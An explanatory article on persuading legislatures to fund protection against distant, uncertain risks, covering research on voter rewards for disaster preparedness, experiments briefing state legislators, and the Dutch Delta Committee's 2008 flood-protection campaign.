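# How to Warn Legislatures About Distant, Uncertain Risks Without Causing Alarm

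## Why do legislatures put off action on distant, uncertain risks?

Scientists, officials and campaigners sometimes ask a legislature to pay now for protection against a harm that may come decades later, or never. The harm might be a flood larger than any on record, a pandemic, or an AI system that its operators can no longer control. Describing the danger accurately, as remote and disputed, gives legislators an easy reason to delay. Advocates who make it sound close may get a quick reaction, but then lose their credibility when nothing happens. Political scientists have studied this kind of delay mostly through natural disasters and pensions, which have decades of spending records.

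A *distant, uncertain risk* is a possible serious harm that nobody expects soon and whose probability, size or date is in dispute. A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that defines what the problem is, who is responsible for it and what they should do. The same sea wall can be presented to a legislature as a public safety measure, a construction contract for a coastal district or another expense for taxpayers. *Alarm* is the belief or feeling that the harm is imminent, which can lead to panic, emergency measures or a refusal to think about the subject. *Urgency* is the judgement that action must start now, whether or not the harm is near.

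A risk can be urgent without being cause for alarm when preparation takes a long time, though people often treat urgency and alarm as the same thing. Suppose a new flood defence takes 25 years to build and engineers expect the old one to hold for about 30. The latest safe starting date is the date of the harm minus the time the work takes, so the legislature has about five years to begin, even though nobody expects a flood for a generation. If the work took two years, it could wait about 28. Doubt about either number is a reason to start sooner, since the old defence may fail early and the new one may take longer than planned.

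For example, after Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. According to Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005, so anyone who called the levees urgent in 1965 was right, but the harm came 40 years later.

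### The legislator's position

Even a legislator who believes a warning has reason to delay. The burdens of acting fall now on people who know they are affected and will complain, such as taxpayers, landowners who may no longer build on a flood plain, and a department that loses part of its budget. The benefits come later, to people who mostly do not know they would have been victims, and some of whom are not yet born.

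Legislators can have a strong incentive to delay even when the case for acting is good. Suppose a measure costs 1 billion a year and removes a 1% annual chance of a storm causing a 200 billion loss. The expected saving is 0.01 × 200 billion, or 2 billion a year, which is twice the cost. But the chance of the loss striking during a four-year term is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. Legislators who vote for the measure spend 4 billion over the term, and 96 times out of 100 there would have been no disaster anyway. In the other four cases, the measure works and voters see a storm that did little damage. Legislators who vote against it have 4 billion to spend on something else and a 96% chance that the loss will not strike before the next election. Even if the legislature kept refusing, the chance of a loss would not pass 50% for about 69 years.

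All this assumes that everybody accepts the 1%. The measure breaks even at an annual chance of 0.5%, so an opponent who honestly puts the figure at 0.3% should vote no. Experience will not settle the argument in time to be useful: four quiet years have a probability of about 96% if the supporter is right and nearly 99% if the opponent is. (The sum also treats a 200 billion loss as exactly 200 times as bad as a loss of 1 billion. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than that should be willing to pay more.)

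People who prevent a disaster have nothing to show for it, and their success can even count against them. Many people came to remember the year 2000 computer problem as a false alarm after programmers had repaired the software in time.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Given this arithmetic, a legislator might expect no thanks for prevention. Later researchers mostly start from Healy and Malhotra's test of whether voters really withhold it. They matched county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending records and a database of disaster damage. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and contingency planning for earthquakes. For each kind of spending, they added up the three years before an election and checked whether the president's party did better in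 a county when spending there rose. They compared each county with itself over time, removed national swings, and accounted for the damage the county had suffered and the party's previous vote there.

Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, with estimates slightly below zero but statistically indistinguishable from it.

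The preparedness spending that voters ignored was useful. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness cut disaster damage by about $7 within a single election cycle and by about $15 over its whole useful life. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra concede that the next project would probably return less, but it would have to return far less to justify spending so much more on relief than on preparedness.

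The study tests several explanations for the difference, and most of them fail. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term did no better than the rest, so confusion about who deserved the credit is probably not the cause. Large projects did no better than small ones. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters were not just forgetting. The form of the money did matter. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it was spent on shared goods such as debris removal. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would also reward direct payments for prevention. The researchers also had no measure of news coverage, so they could not distinguish voters who did not care about preparedness from voters who had never heard of it.

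Researchers have since disagreed about whether voters really prefer relief to preparedness. Some, including Marple and Post (2023), still hold that voters are less willing to fund preparedness. But Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, point out that election returns show only what people acted on, not what they want. They asked Americans directly in two national surveys. Large majorities favoured more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief, and were more willing to reward a candidate for it. The preference held when respondents heard arguments for putting relief first and when they faced trade-offs against taxes and other programmes. Because people may not vote the way they answer surveys, the researchers also looked at real ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed about as often as other measures. They also re-examined an earlier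 survey by Bechtel and Mannino that asked respondents to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness.

Legislators may put off prevention because they underestimate voters' support for it. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) ran a survey experiment on US state legislators and the public and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues' summary of the result, the legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. A legislator who thinks prevention is unpopular has no reason to publicise it, and voters cannot reward prevention they never hear about.

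Both bodies of evidence can be right. Voters did not reward prevention in the elections that Healy and Malhotra studied, but people say they want it when asked about it. This is fairly good news for anyone trying to persuade a legislature, because informing people is easier than making them care. Short, who co-wrote the survey, goes further in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). He tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, the project has support from both parties, and officials explain what catastrophic losses it is meant to avoid. Those are demanding conditions. The surveys asked about floods, storms and epidemics, which people have seen, so support for protection against something that has never happened could well be weaker.

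### When legislatures do pay early

Some elected governments do impose costs today for benefits decades away. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) uses the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to examine what those governments have in common. He finds three hurdles: electoral risk, the difficulty of predicting a policy's effects over decades, and resistance from interest groups that would rather take from others than invest. In *Governing for the Future*, Boston (2014) restates these as conditions. Long-term investment is most likely when politicians are fairly safe from losing office, when political elites agree that the policy will bring the intended benefits and is unlikely to fail, and when the organised groups that would bear the cost find it acceptable compared with their alternatives.

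The condition about organised groups is the least obvious. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008), an earlier article, illustrates it with pension reforms in the United States and Britain. In 1977 the United States enacted what was then its largest single peacetime tax increase to shore up Social Security, the public pension system. The cost passed 0.4% of GDP a year in the first four years, and forecasters expected the increase to hold benefits steady until 2029 with no further rise in contributions. A second reform in 1983 imposed more early costs. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain had a large, disciplined majority and far fewer checks on its power, but it mostly postponed the costs. Its 1986 cuts to the earnings-related state pension would take full effect only in 2010.

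Britain did not pay early, even though its government was relatively free from political pressure. Jacobs argues that business and labour groups look further ahead than most voters, but would rather shift a future cost onto someone else than pay to reduce it. They accept paying when political institutions stop them from shifting the cost. American institutions spread power across branches and chambers, which made it hard to put the whole cost on one group.

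Pensions are in some ways an easier case, though. Actuaries can count the future pensioners, and the people who stand to lose are already organised. With a distant, uncertain risk, experts may disagree about whether the harm will come at all, and often no organised group expects to suffer it.

### Attention and its decline

Jacobs traces electoral risk to the scarcity of voters' attention, which also shifts over time. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that the public's sense of crisis over most domestic problems follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, and has little to do with changes in the problem itself. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages. In the first, only specialists care about the problem. In the second, the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it quickly. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost them.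 Interest declines in the fourth, and in the fifth the issue receives little attention for a long period, with occasional revivals. The stages vary in length from issue to issue, so the cycle is not much use for forecasting.

Hurricane Katrina was a *focusing event*, a sudden and visible event that draws political attention to a problem. In January 2005, months before the storm, experts described the flood danger in California's Central Valley as a time bomb, but no large-scale action followed. In 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds with 64% of the vote, and the supporters' ballot argument cited Katrina. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection the top concern. The two questions differ, so the real drop was probably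 smaller than it looks, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of it.

Most disasters do not create even that brief opportunity. Healy and Malhotra found that damage in a county did not significantly raise preparedness spending there.

### A scale of outcomes

Because attention fades, it matters a good deal what a warning achieves while attention lasts. Outcomes in a legislature can be ranked on a six-step scale.

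| Step | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|
| Attention | Members hold a hearing, ask questions or take a briefing |
| Public statement | Members give speeches, sign a letter or pass a non-binding resolution |
| Bill | A member introduces a text that would create duties or authorise spending |
| Law | The legislature passes the text and it takes effect |
| Money | The legislature appropriates funds and an agency spends them |
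| Money renewed | A later legislature or government, perhaps of another party, keeps paying |

A *costly commitment* is a law, budget or duty that imposes real costs, so nothing above the fourth row of the table qualifies, and a law without duties or funds may not qualify either. Further down the table, the audience and its questions change. A member deciding whether to attend a hearing wants to know if the subject is interesting, while a budget committee wants to know why this should be funded before a hospital. A frightening account of the danger may fill the hearing room without helping to persuade the committee, which needs a cost estimate and a plan.

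Project Impact, a US federal programme of the late 1990s, got as far as the fifth step. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and participants told interviewers that they valued it. It may also have won votes for the Democrats, who held the presidency. The change in their vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in participating counties, though Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes. The incoming Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area. The programme later received some of the credit for limiting the damage there.

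## What moves legislators when they are told about a risk?

Most experiments on persuasive messages use members of the public, often students or volunteers from online panels, because legislators are few and hard to reach. An advocate who applies the results to legislators has to assume that they respond to messages much as other people do. That assumption may not hold, because legislators have voting records to defend and budgets to balance, they hear constantly from paid advocates, and many of them regularly use stories to persuade others.

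A few political scientists have run experiments on legislators, mostly in American state legislatures, which together have more than 7,000 members. The messages they tested were about AI policy, childcare, veterans' benefits and university funding, so the results show more about how legislators respond to information than about how they respond to a distant, uncertain risk.

### Getting a legislator's attention

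Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran the largest of these experiments, described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. The message contained a story, expert information or a plain description of the think tank, and it presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

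Every email also invited the recipient to a webinar on AI for state legislators, held that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Among members of both parties, the ethical messages did as well as the economic ones.

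Those percentages are relative increases. If 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the plain description (an invented figure), about 13 would have responded to either of the other messages. A click also takes little effort, and an assistant may have done the clicking. The experiment did not test whether anybody changed their mind about AI or voted differently, so its results are evidence only about attention, the lowest step on the scale of outcomes. Advocates don't seem to need a moving story to interest a legislator in a technical subject, or to present it as a race with China.

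Offices in well-staffed, full-time legislatures engaged more. Schiff and Schiff see this as a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information were the hardest to interest. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI also engaged more. If they were curious because the subject was new, the same email would probably do less well now that AI is familiar.

### A story that failed

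Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found a story much less effective. In late August 2019 they invited all 7,387 state and territorial legislators with a valid email address to take a survey, then sent eight reminders and made three rounds of phone calls. After removing incomplete answers and anyone who had spent under 20 seconds on a message, they had 623 legislators, about 8% of those invited. Democrats were more likely to take part than Republicans, and women more likely than men.

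The survey covered three measures: subsidies to help parents pay for childcare, incentives to open more good and affordable childcare centres, and incentives for providers to train their staff and pay them a living wage. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to four groups. One group read no message. Another read a plain 521-word argument for the measures. A third read the same argument inside a story about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who were struggling to find affordable care for their two children so that Alisha could go back to work. The last group read the plain argument and a shortened version of the story.

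The table shows the effect of the full story on four outcomes, each measured on a scale from 1 to 7. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the story had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Outcome | Story against no message | Story against plain argument |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the three measures | −0.27 (p = 0.210) | −0.31 (p = 0.174) |
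| Intention to promote them | −0.36 (p = 0.044) | −0.24 (p = 0.205) |
| Agreement with arguments in favour | −0.30 (p = 0.063) | −0.37 (p = 0.031) |
| Agreement with arguments against | +0.42 (p = 0.022) | +0.49 (p = 0.012) |

The story lowered legislators' stated willingness to discuss the measures with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask staff for a brief. It also made them agree more with objections, such as the claim that state spending on childcare is wasteful. It did not detectably lower support for the measures themselves. The plain argument did not raise support either.

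The study shows fairly clearly that the story did not help, but it provides only some evidence that the story hurt. All the estimates in the table are unfavorable to the story, but they come from the same people answering related questions, so they are not separate confirmations. The drop of 0.36 points is less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and its p-value of 0.044 would not be significant after the usual correction for testing two main outcomes. Legislators who read the shortened story along with the argument did not differ significantly from those who read the argument alone.

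Party mattered much more than wording. Republicans' support for the measures was almost 3 points lower than Democrats', and the story reduced agreement with the favourable arguments more among Republicans. Fiscal liberals' support started at 6.36 out of 7, so no message could have raised it much.

That same autumn, the team tested the same messages on the general public. The story, which did not persuade legislators, raised support among people of both parties. It also worked better than the plain argument among those least likely to agree at the start.

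Winett and colleagues can only guess at the reasons. Most of the legislatures had recently debated childcare, so members may have had a record to defend. Legislators also control the money, and they have to weigh an appeal against budget limits and deals with colleagues. They use stories to advance their own goals, so they may recognise the technique when others use it. The message stressed fairness to all families, which conservatives may have heard as a partisan cue.

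### Why the two results differ

The two findings do not contradict each other, because a story can make an email worth opening and still leave the reader unconvinced by the policy. Opening a link takes a few seconds, while promoting a bill requires a legislator's time and goodwill. The comparisons also differed. The AI stories were tested against a description of a think tank, which is not hard to beat, and the childcare story was tested against no message.

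Another difference is that childcare subsidies divided the parties before anyone read about Alisha and Jason, while AI in 2021 was not yet a partisan issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) followed up the email experiment with a survey of the same legislatures in late 2021 and early 2022. Only 129 offices replied, about 2% of those contacted, so the researchers also studied debates over AI regulations passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support across parties, even for fairly controversial rules.

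According to the case studies, advocates could choose which existing policy area to link AI to, such as insurance pricing or criminal justice, and avoid those the parties were already fighting over. Legislators also deferred to experts whom neither party regarded as opponents. Cooperation became harder once AI was tied to issues associated with one party, lobbyists had organised and the proposals had grown stricter. The case studies covered only laws that passed, which probably makes cooperation look easier than it was. Still, they suggest that advocates have the most freedom in how they describe an issue before it becomes associated with a party.

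Other recent work on officials and AI mostly records their opinions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023. It identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, in which Horowitz and Kahn asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars. Surveys like these can show where a policy has support, but not which message would increase it.

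### Who brings the information

In 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously praised Albert DeSalvo, known as the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control". A member had proposed the resolution as a prank on his colleagues. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) uses the episode to introduce the serious problem that legislators vote on far more than they can study.

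Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, studied how legislators respond to learning more about a bill. He arranged briefings in a state legislature on behalf of its Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs. According to his account in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he met about 75 legislators in an unnamed Southern state and briefed each on four bills, picked at random from 16 real ones. He could then compare how legislators treated the bills he had briefed them on with how they treated the rest.

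Briefings raised cosponsorship, in which a member publicly signs up to support a bill, by 60%, or about 5 percentage points. One briefing criticised a bill for a drafting flaw, and members who received it were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. Gratitude for a visit is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, since members followed the content even when it was unfavourable.

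Zelizer suggests that briefings work by reducing uncertainty, because some legislators take no position on a bill that they don't understand. Advocates of protection against remote harms can therefore use a briefing to explain what a flood defence bill would do and cost, though they still can't tell legislators when the flood will come. Briefings also widened existing divisions, since they persuaded members who already leaned towards a bill but not those who were unlikely to support it.

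The same information can fail when somebody else delivers it. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018. The first took place in a Southern legislature and included 81 of the 99 members of the lower house. A staffer for the Veterans' Caucus briefed some members, and a citizen advocate gave the same information to others. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern with good connections, and he managed to meet 22 of the 24 members assigned to him. His briefings had no detectable effect on cosponsorship. The staffer's raised it by about 4 percentage points. (The raw difference was over 10 points, but by chance the staffer's briefings had covered a different mix of bills.)

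In the other three experiments, professional advocates for colleges and universities in a Northern state emailed research on funding programmes to randomly chosen members and asked for public support on Twitter. These emails also had no detectable effect, but the evidence is weaker because some members may never have read them. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted support.

Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may have more credibility than outside advocates. But the face-to-face experiment compared one staffer with one advocate, so some of the difference could come from the two people rather than their jobs. If credibility explains the difference, outside groups such as ControlAI, which briefs legislators on AI risk, might do better to give their evidence to a legislature's own research staff or to a cross-party caucus.

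Constituents and colleagues can also influence legislators. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which calls from an interest group's staff did not win legislators' support, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Winett and colleagues likewise suggest persuading constituents first, so that legislators feel free to change position. This could matter for disaster prevention, where state legislators have underestimated how much their voters care. Legislators also copy each other. Zelizer found that a briefing and a signal from a close colleague together raised support by more than the sum of their separate effects, so a few well-informed members may be more effective than a mass mailing.

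Legislators can respond to evidence despite party loyalty. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether it suited Republicans or Democrats.

That seems to clash with the veterans' experiment, in which briefings widened divisions, but a survey answer commits an official to nothing, while cosponsorship is public. An official may accept a finding and still decline to sign a bill. The word "established" also limits how far Lee's result applies. Experts often disagree about the probability or date of a distant, uncertain risk, and the result does not show how officials respond to a range of estimates or to two experts who contradict each other.

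### How politicians handle risk and delay

A legislator who accepts the evidence still has to decide whether to act now. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared how sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and people outside politics performed on decision tasks, and found the politicians at least as prone to common errors of judgement.

Politicians leaned more strongly towards whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. This makes it harder to win support for a new flood defence or safety agency, but helps protect an existing one. They were also more inclined to keep investing in a project because they had already spent money on it. An advocate might therefore ask for a small first payment and expect later ones to come more easily. Relying on this is risky, though, because the government kept the New Orleans levee project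 going for 40 years without finishing it.

*Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) found that wording also changed attitudes to risk in a survey of 440 American local politicians. The survey used a modified version of a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save the same number on average, and people usually choose the certain one. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that the certain option means 400 people die, people usually choose the gamble.

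For a legislature, spending money on prevention is a certain loss, while doing nothing is a gamble. A warning that dwells on losses could therefore backfire by making members more willing to gamble on doing nothing. But the puzzle uses odds of one in three, and people often treat very small chances differently, which is one reason they buy insurance. These experiments do not settle how a legislator would respond to a 1% annual risk.

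People also tend to value a benefit less the longer they must wait for it. Economists describe this impatience with a discount rate, *r*. A benefit *B* arriving in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. Preventing 100 million in damage 25 years from now is therefore worth about 48 million today at a rate of 3%, but only about 9 million at 10%. Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians' preferences about the future differ from other people's, so advocates cannot safely predict a budget committee's vote from estimates of the public's patience.

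### What the experiments leave out

These studies measured clicks, survey answers, tweets, cosponsorships and votes on one badly drafted bill, but none measured sustained spending. Two of the lobbying experiments concerned real items in a state budget, but the researchers counted tweets because legislators in that state do not vote on individual items.

The studies' designs would have made it hard to measure effects on legislation or lasting commitment. Nine of the 16 veterans' bills in the Southern legislature became law, but the researchers had briefed some members and not others on each bill, so they could not tell whether the briefings helped any bill pass. To test lasting commitment, they would need to randomise briefings across whole programmes or legislatures and then track funding through several elections.

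The members would change in the meantime. When Camp and colleagues repeated their Northern experiment a year later, 26 of the 206 legislators had not been members the year before. At that rate, about half the members would be new within five years, and many of the people deciding whether to keep paying would never have received the original briefing.

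## How did a Dutch committee win long-term flood spending without a flood?

Past cases can show whether a message led to spending, although nobody randomised them and more than one explanation usually fits. In 2008 a Dutch advisory committee asked for 1 to 1.5 billion euros a year until 2100 to protect the country from floods the committee did not expect soon. The cabinet endorsed the advice nine days after publication.

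### Two committees

The Netherlands had paid for flood protection on this scale before, after a catastrophe. In February 1953 a North Sea storm surge broke the dykes in the south-west and killed more than 1,800 people. That month the government set up the first Delta Committee to decide which engineering works the flooded region needed. The committee introduced the idea of setting protection levels by weighing the probability of a flood against its consequences. Its advice led to the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers along the south-western coast.

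The Dutch cabinet appointed the second Delta Committee in September 2007, although no disaster had prompted it. The committee was to work out how the coast and the low-lying land behind it could cope with climate change over the next two centuries. Its chairman, Cees Veerman, was a Christian Democrat and former agriculture minister. In his foreword to the final report, *Working together with water* (Deltacommissie, 2008), he wrote that the first committee had faced an acute threat, but for the second "the threat is not acute, but our mandate is nevertheless urgent". He saw "absolutely no reason for panic" and pointed out that the government had, unusually, asked for advice in order to avoid a disaster.

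### The case the committee made

Much of the urgency came from the state of the existing dykes. A 2006 audit had found that 24% of the country's flood defences fell below the legal standard, and inspectors could not determine whether another 32% met it. The standards dated from the 1960s, and the dykes now protected far more wealth. Nearly 9 million people lived in the protected lowlands, which produced about 65% of national income. None of these facts depended on a forecast, so even members of parliament who doubted every climate projection had a reason to vote for repairs.

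The committee advised planners to plan for a sea-level rise of 0.65 to 1.3 m by 2100 and 2 to 4 m by 2200, including the sinking of the land. It called these figures plausible upper limits and said the sea was unlikely to exceed them, but used them because it did not want to leave later generations with decisions they could not undo if the climate turned out worse than hoped.

These high figures influenced the first decades of work less than their prominence suggests. For 2050, the committee relied on existing scenarios from KNMI, the national weather institute, which implied a rise of only 0.2 to 0.4 m. It saw no short-term need to change measures already based on those scenarios.

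The Deltacommissie also estimated that the programme would cost 1.2 to 1.6 billion euros a year until 2050 and 0.9 to 1.5 billion a year for the rest of the century. The annual cost until 2050 was between 0.2% and 0.3% of Dutch national income, which was about 550 billion euros in 2007. The committee compared these costs with an estimate that floods through all the country's ring dykes would cause about 190 billion euros of damage. Without new measures, that damage would rise to 400 to 800 billion in 2040 and 3,700 billion in 2100. The 2100 figure is the least useful because it depends heavily on assumed economic growth and is based on a sea-level rise of 1.5 m, which is above the committee's own upper limit.

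A rough sum shows how much of the case rested on the future. The legal standard for the big rivers was a defence that would hold against anything short of a flow expected once in 1,250 years. If every area faced that annual chance of flooding, the expected damage would be 190 billion ÷ 1,250, or about 0.15 billion euros a year, roughly a tenth of the cost of the programme. To justify the spending, one also had to count the dykes that fell short of the standard, the rising sea, the growing wealth behind the defences and the lives at risk. (The programme was also meant to secure fresh water and protect nature, which the sum ignores.)

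The committee recommended that the government set new safety standards by around 2013 and that flood protection be improved by a factor of ten before 2050. Some later steps were tied to sea level rather than a fixed date. For example, the storm barrier in the Eastern Scheldt estuary could stay in use until the sea had risen by about 1 m, which the committee did not expect before 2075. Parliament could therefore agree to start without first agreeing on how fast the sea would rise.

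The committee set all of this within a story about the country. Veerman wrote that water had shaped the Dutch landscape, economy and way of governing, including the water boards, the regional bodies that manage dykes and drainage. The report opened with a poem about water by Ida Gerhardt and took its subtitle, "A living land builds for its future", from a monument on the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closed off an inland sea in 1932. The committee insisted that the challenge was not primarily a threat. Flood defences could carry roads, and a coast built outwards with sand could make room for nature and recreation.

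Verduijn, Meijerink and Leroy (2012) argue that framing was the key to the committee's success. They write that the committee put climate adaptation on the political agenda and persuaded the media, the public and politicians to accept most of its view of the problem, and that its recommendations were starting to become policy. They consider its most important strategies to be following the established story about the need to adapt to climate change, appealing to the Dutch identity as people of a delta, creating a sense of urgency and of a shared task, and using a crisis narrative.

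### Did the committee avoid alarm?

The report's crisis narrative is odd, given that its foreword rules out panic. But the committee did avoid alarm about timing. It said plainly that the danger was not acute and proposed decades of steady work with no emergency measures.

The committee was much less restrained about how bad the harm could be. Its report called the consequences of a flood "unimaginable" and quoted the interior minister, who had described the worst scenarios as highly improbable but catastrophic for the entire country. A box on potential damage cited New Orleans, where Hurricane Katrina did $27 billion of direct damage to homes and public infrastructure alone, compared with a pre-storm estimate of $16.8 billion in potential damage.

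The 2008 press release went further, presenting climate change and sea-level rise as "facts" and putting the figures for 2100 and 2200 near the top. *Navigating frames* (Vink, 2015) compares it with the announcements of two other Dutch flood programmes, from 1996 and 2010. Vink observes that a rise of 2 to 4 m is comparable to the most dramatic floods the Dutch can think of. He concludes that the release followed the logic of a crisis, in which a central authority takes charge for the nation's sake and flood safety is placed above ordinary political bargaining.

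The caveats also weakened in shorter versions of the message. In the full report, the rise "should be taken into account". In a separate English summary, the Delta Committee wrote that it "should be expected", which sounds like a forecast, though the same paragraph still called the figures plausible upper limits. Vink reports that the word "plausible" disappeared from the summary and the press release. This slightly overstates the change, since the summary in the English edition keeps the word and the release, in his own translation, still includes the phrase "possible upper limits".

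The committee told a story about a crisis, but it set the crisis in the future and said what would prevent it. A careful reader would have learned that the country was fairly safe for now and that the highest figures were unlikely. Someone who saw only the headlines might have expected the sea to rise by more than a metre by 2100. The committee was honest about when the crisis would come but somewhat less careful about how likely it was, which is what its critics attacked.

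### The dispute over 1.3 metres

The upper limits came from KNMI's *Exploring high-end climate change scenarios for flood protection of the Netherlands*, a study that the committee had commissioned from more than 20 climate scientists. The scientists looked for unlikely, high-impact outcomes. They assumed global warming of 2 to 6°C by 2100, in line with the most severe emissions scenario then used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

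They could not settle on a single range because published estimates of a gravitational effect disagreed widely. A large ice sheet attracts the sea around it. When the ice melts, the attraction weakens and water moves away, so the sea falls close to the ice sheet, rises a little at moderate distances and rises by more than the global average far away. A shorter account of the work, KNMI's *High-end climate change scenarios for flood protection of the Netherlands*, gives two high-end ranges, one for each extreme of the published estimates. The table compares them with the institute's ordinary scenarios from 2006 and with the committee's figures. The last column adds 0.10 m for the sinking of the land, as the committee did.

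| Projection for the Dutch coast in 2100 | Sea-level rise | With sinking land |
|---|---|---|
| KNMI scenarios of 2006 | 0.35 to 0.85 m | 0.45 to 0.95 m |
| High-end study, first estimate of gravity | 0.40 to 1.05 m | 0.50 to 1.15 m |
| High-end study, second estimate of gravity | −0.05 to 1.15 m | 0.05 to 1.25 m |
| Delta Committee | 0.55 to 1.20 m | 0.65 to 1.30 m |

The committee's figure is only 5 to 15 cm higher than the scientists' at the top of the range, but 15 to 60 cm higher at the bottom. The committee had left the gravity effect out of its main figures, saying the science was unsettled, and discussed it in footnotes and an appendix. Vink found that this choice was partly political. One person he interviewed asked whether a range of 0 to 1.3 m would help anyone who wanted a clear message. The main text did not include a range starting near zero, which would have given opponents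 an obvious argument for waiting.

According to Vink, after the report came out, several scientists who had worked on the high-end study accused Veerman of going beyond what they had agreed, and the argument reached the newspapers. They disputed his interpretation of the figures more than the figures themselves. In parliament, Neppérus complained in *Motie van het lid Neppérus* (2008) that the justification for the "extreme scenario" was still missing three months after publication, and asked the government to supply it before the new year.

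The government later moved away from the high figures. When it announced the resulting Delta Programme in 2010, it praised "Dutch level-headedness", relied on the 2006 scenarios and said it wanted to avoid taking too many or too few measures, or taking them too early or too late. The press release did not mention climate change. The programme still explains on its website that it bases its main decisions on measured changes and KNMI's scenarios, not on the committee's extremes.

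Vink notes that the policies stayed largely the same, though on a longer timetable. This is the best evidence in the case about what effect the high-end numbers had. The policies continued after the numbers were no longer used, so the numbers were not needed to sustain them. The numbers may still have been needed to get the policies adopted, but the only evidence for this is that committee members thought so. According to Vink, they commissioned the study partly to create a sense of urgency.

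Later research has made the committee's figure of 1.3 m look more plausible than it did to its critics. NL Times' *Rising sea levels could put Netherlands under 48 cm of water* (2019) reported that only drastic cuts in emissions could keep the rise below 1 m. It quoted the researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot, who considered 2 m by 2100 "not at all unlikely". Hers is one view, and nobody will know the answer for decades. Even if the committee turns out to be right about the danger, it told readers too little about the uncertainty by leaving out the lower end of the range.

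### Winning support before publication

The critics had little effect in 2008, partly because many potential critics had already taken part. Vink and two colleagues interviewed members of the committee and its staff in 2011. The interviewees had good reason to describe their work as skilful, but much of what they described was ordinary lobbying and drafting, and some of it was unflattering.

Through its members, the committee had contacts in most of the places that mattered. Besides Veerman, it included a climate scientist, a coastal engineer, a mayor, an investment economist, a journalist, a former senior civil servant from the environment ministry and the head of a dredging company. The dredging industry stood to gain because the committee recommended putting 85 million cubic metres of sand on the coast each year. Eight senior civil servants staffed the secretariat. Several of them told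 the committee what their home departments would resist and warned those departments what to expect.

Early on, the members met at Veerman's farm and flew over the delta together. They agreed that the country had the money and engineering skill to protect itself, and that its main weakness was how it organised and funded the work. They believed they had to finish while the cabinet was still in office, because the next one would have other priorities. They wanted to present a single clear story but leave enough open for politicians to bargain over.

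The committee changed its wording after objections from its own members. Some members wanted to recommend "breach-free" dykes, so wide or strong that they could hardly fail. The coastal engineer, Marcel Stive, refused to call them that because every dyke has some chance of collapse. Veerman suggested "Delta Dykes", a name that avoided a false promise and reminded people of the Delta Works.

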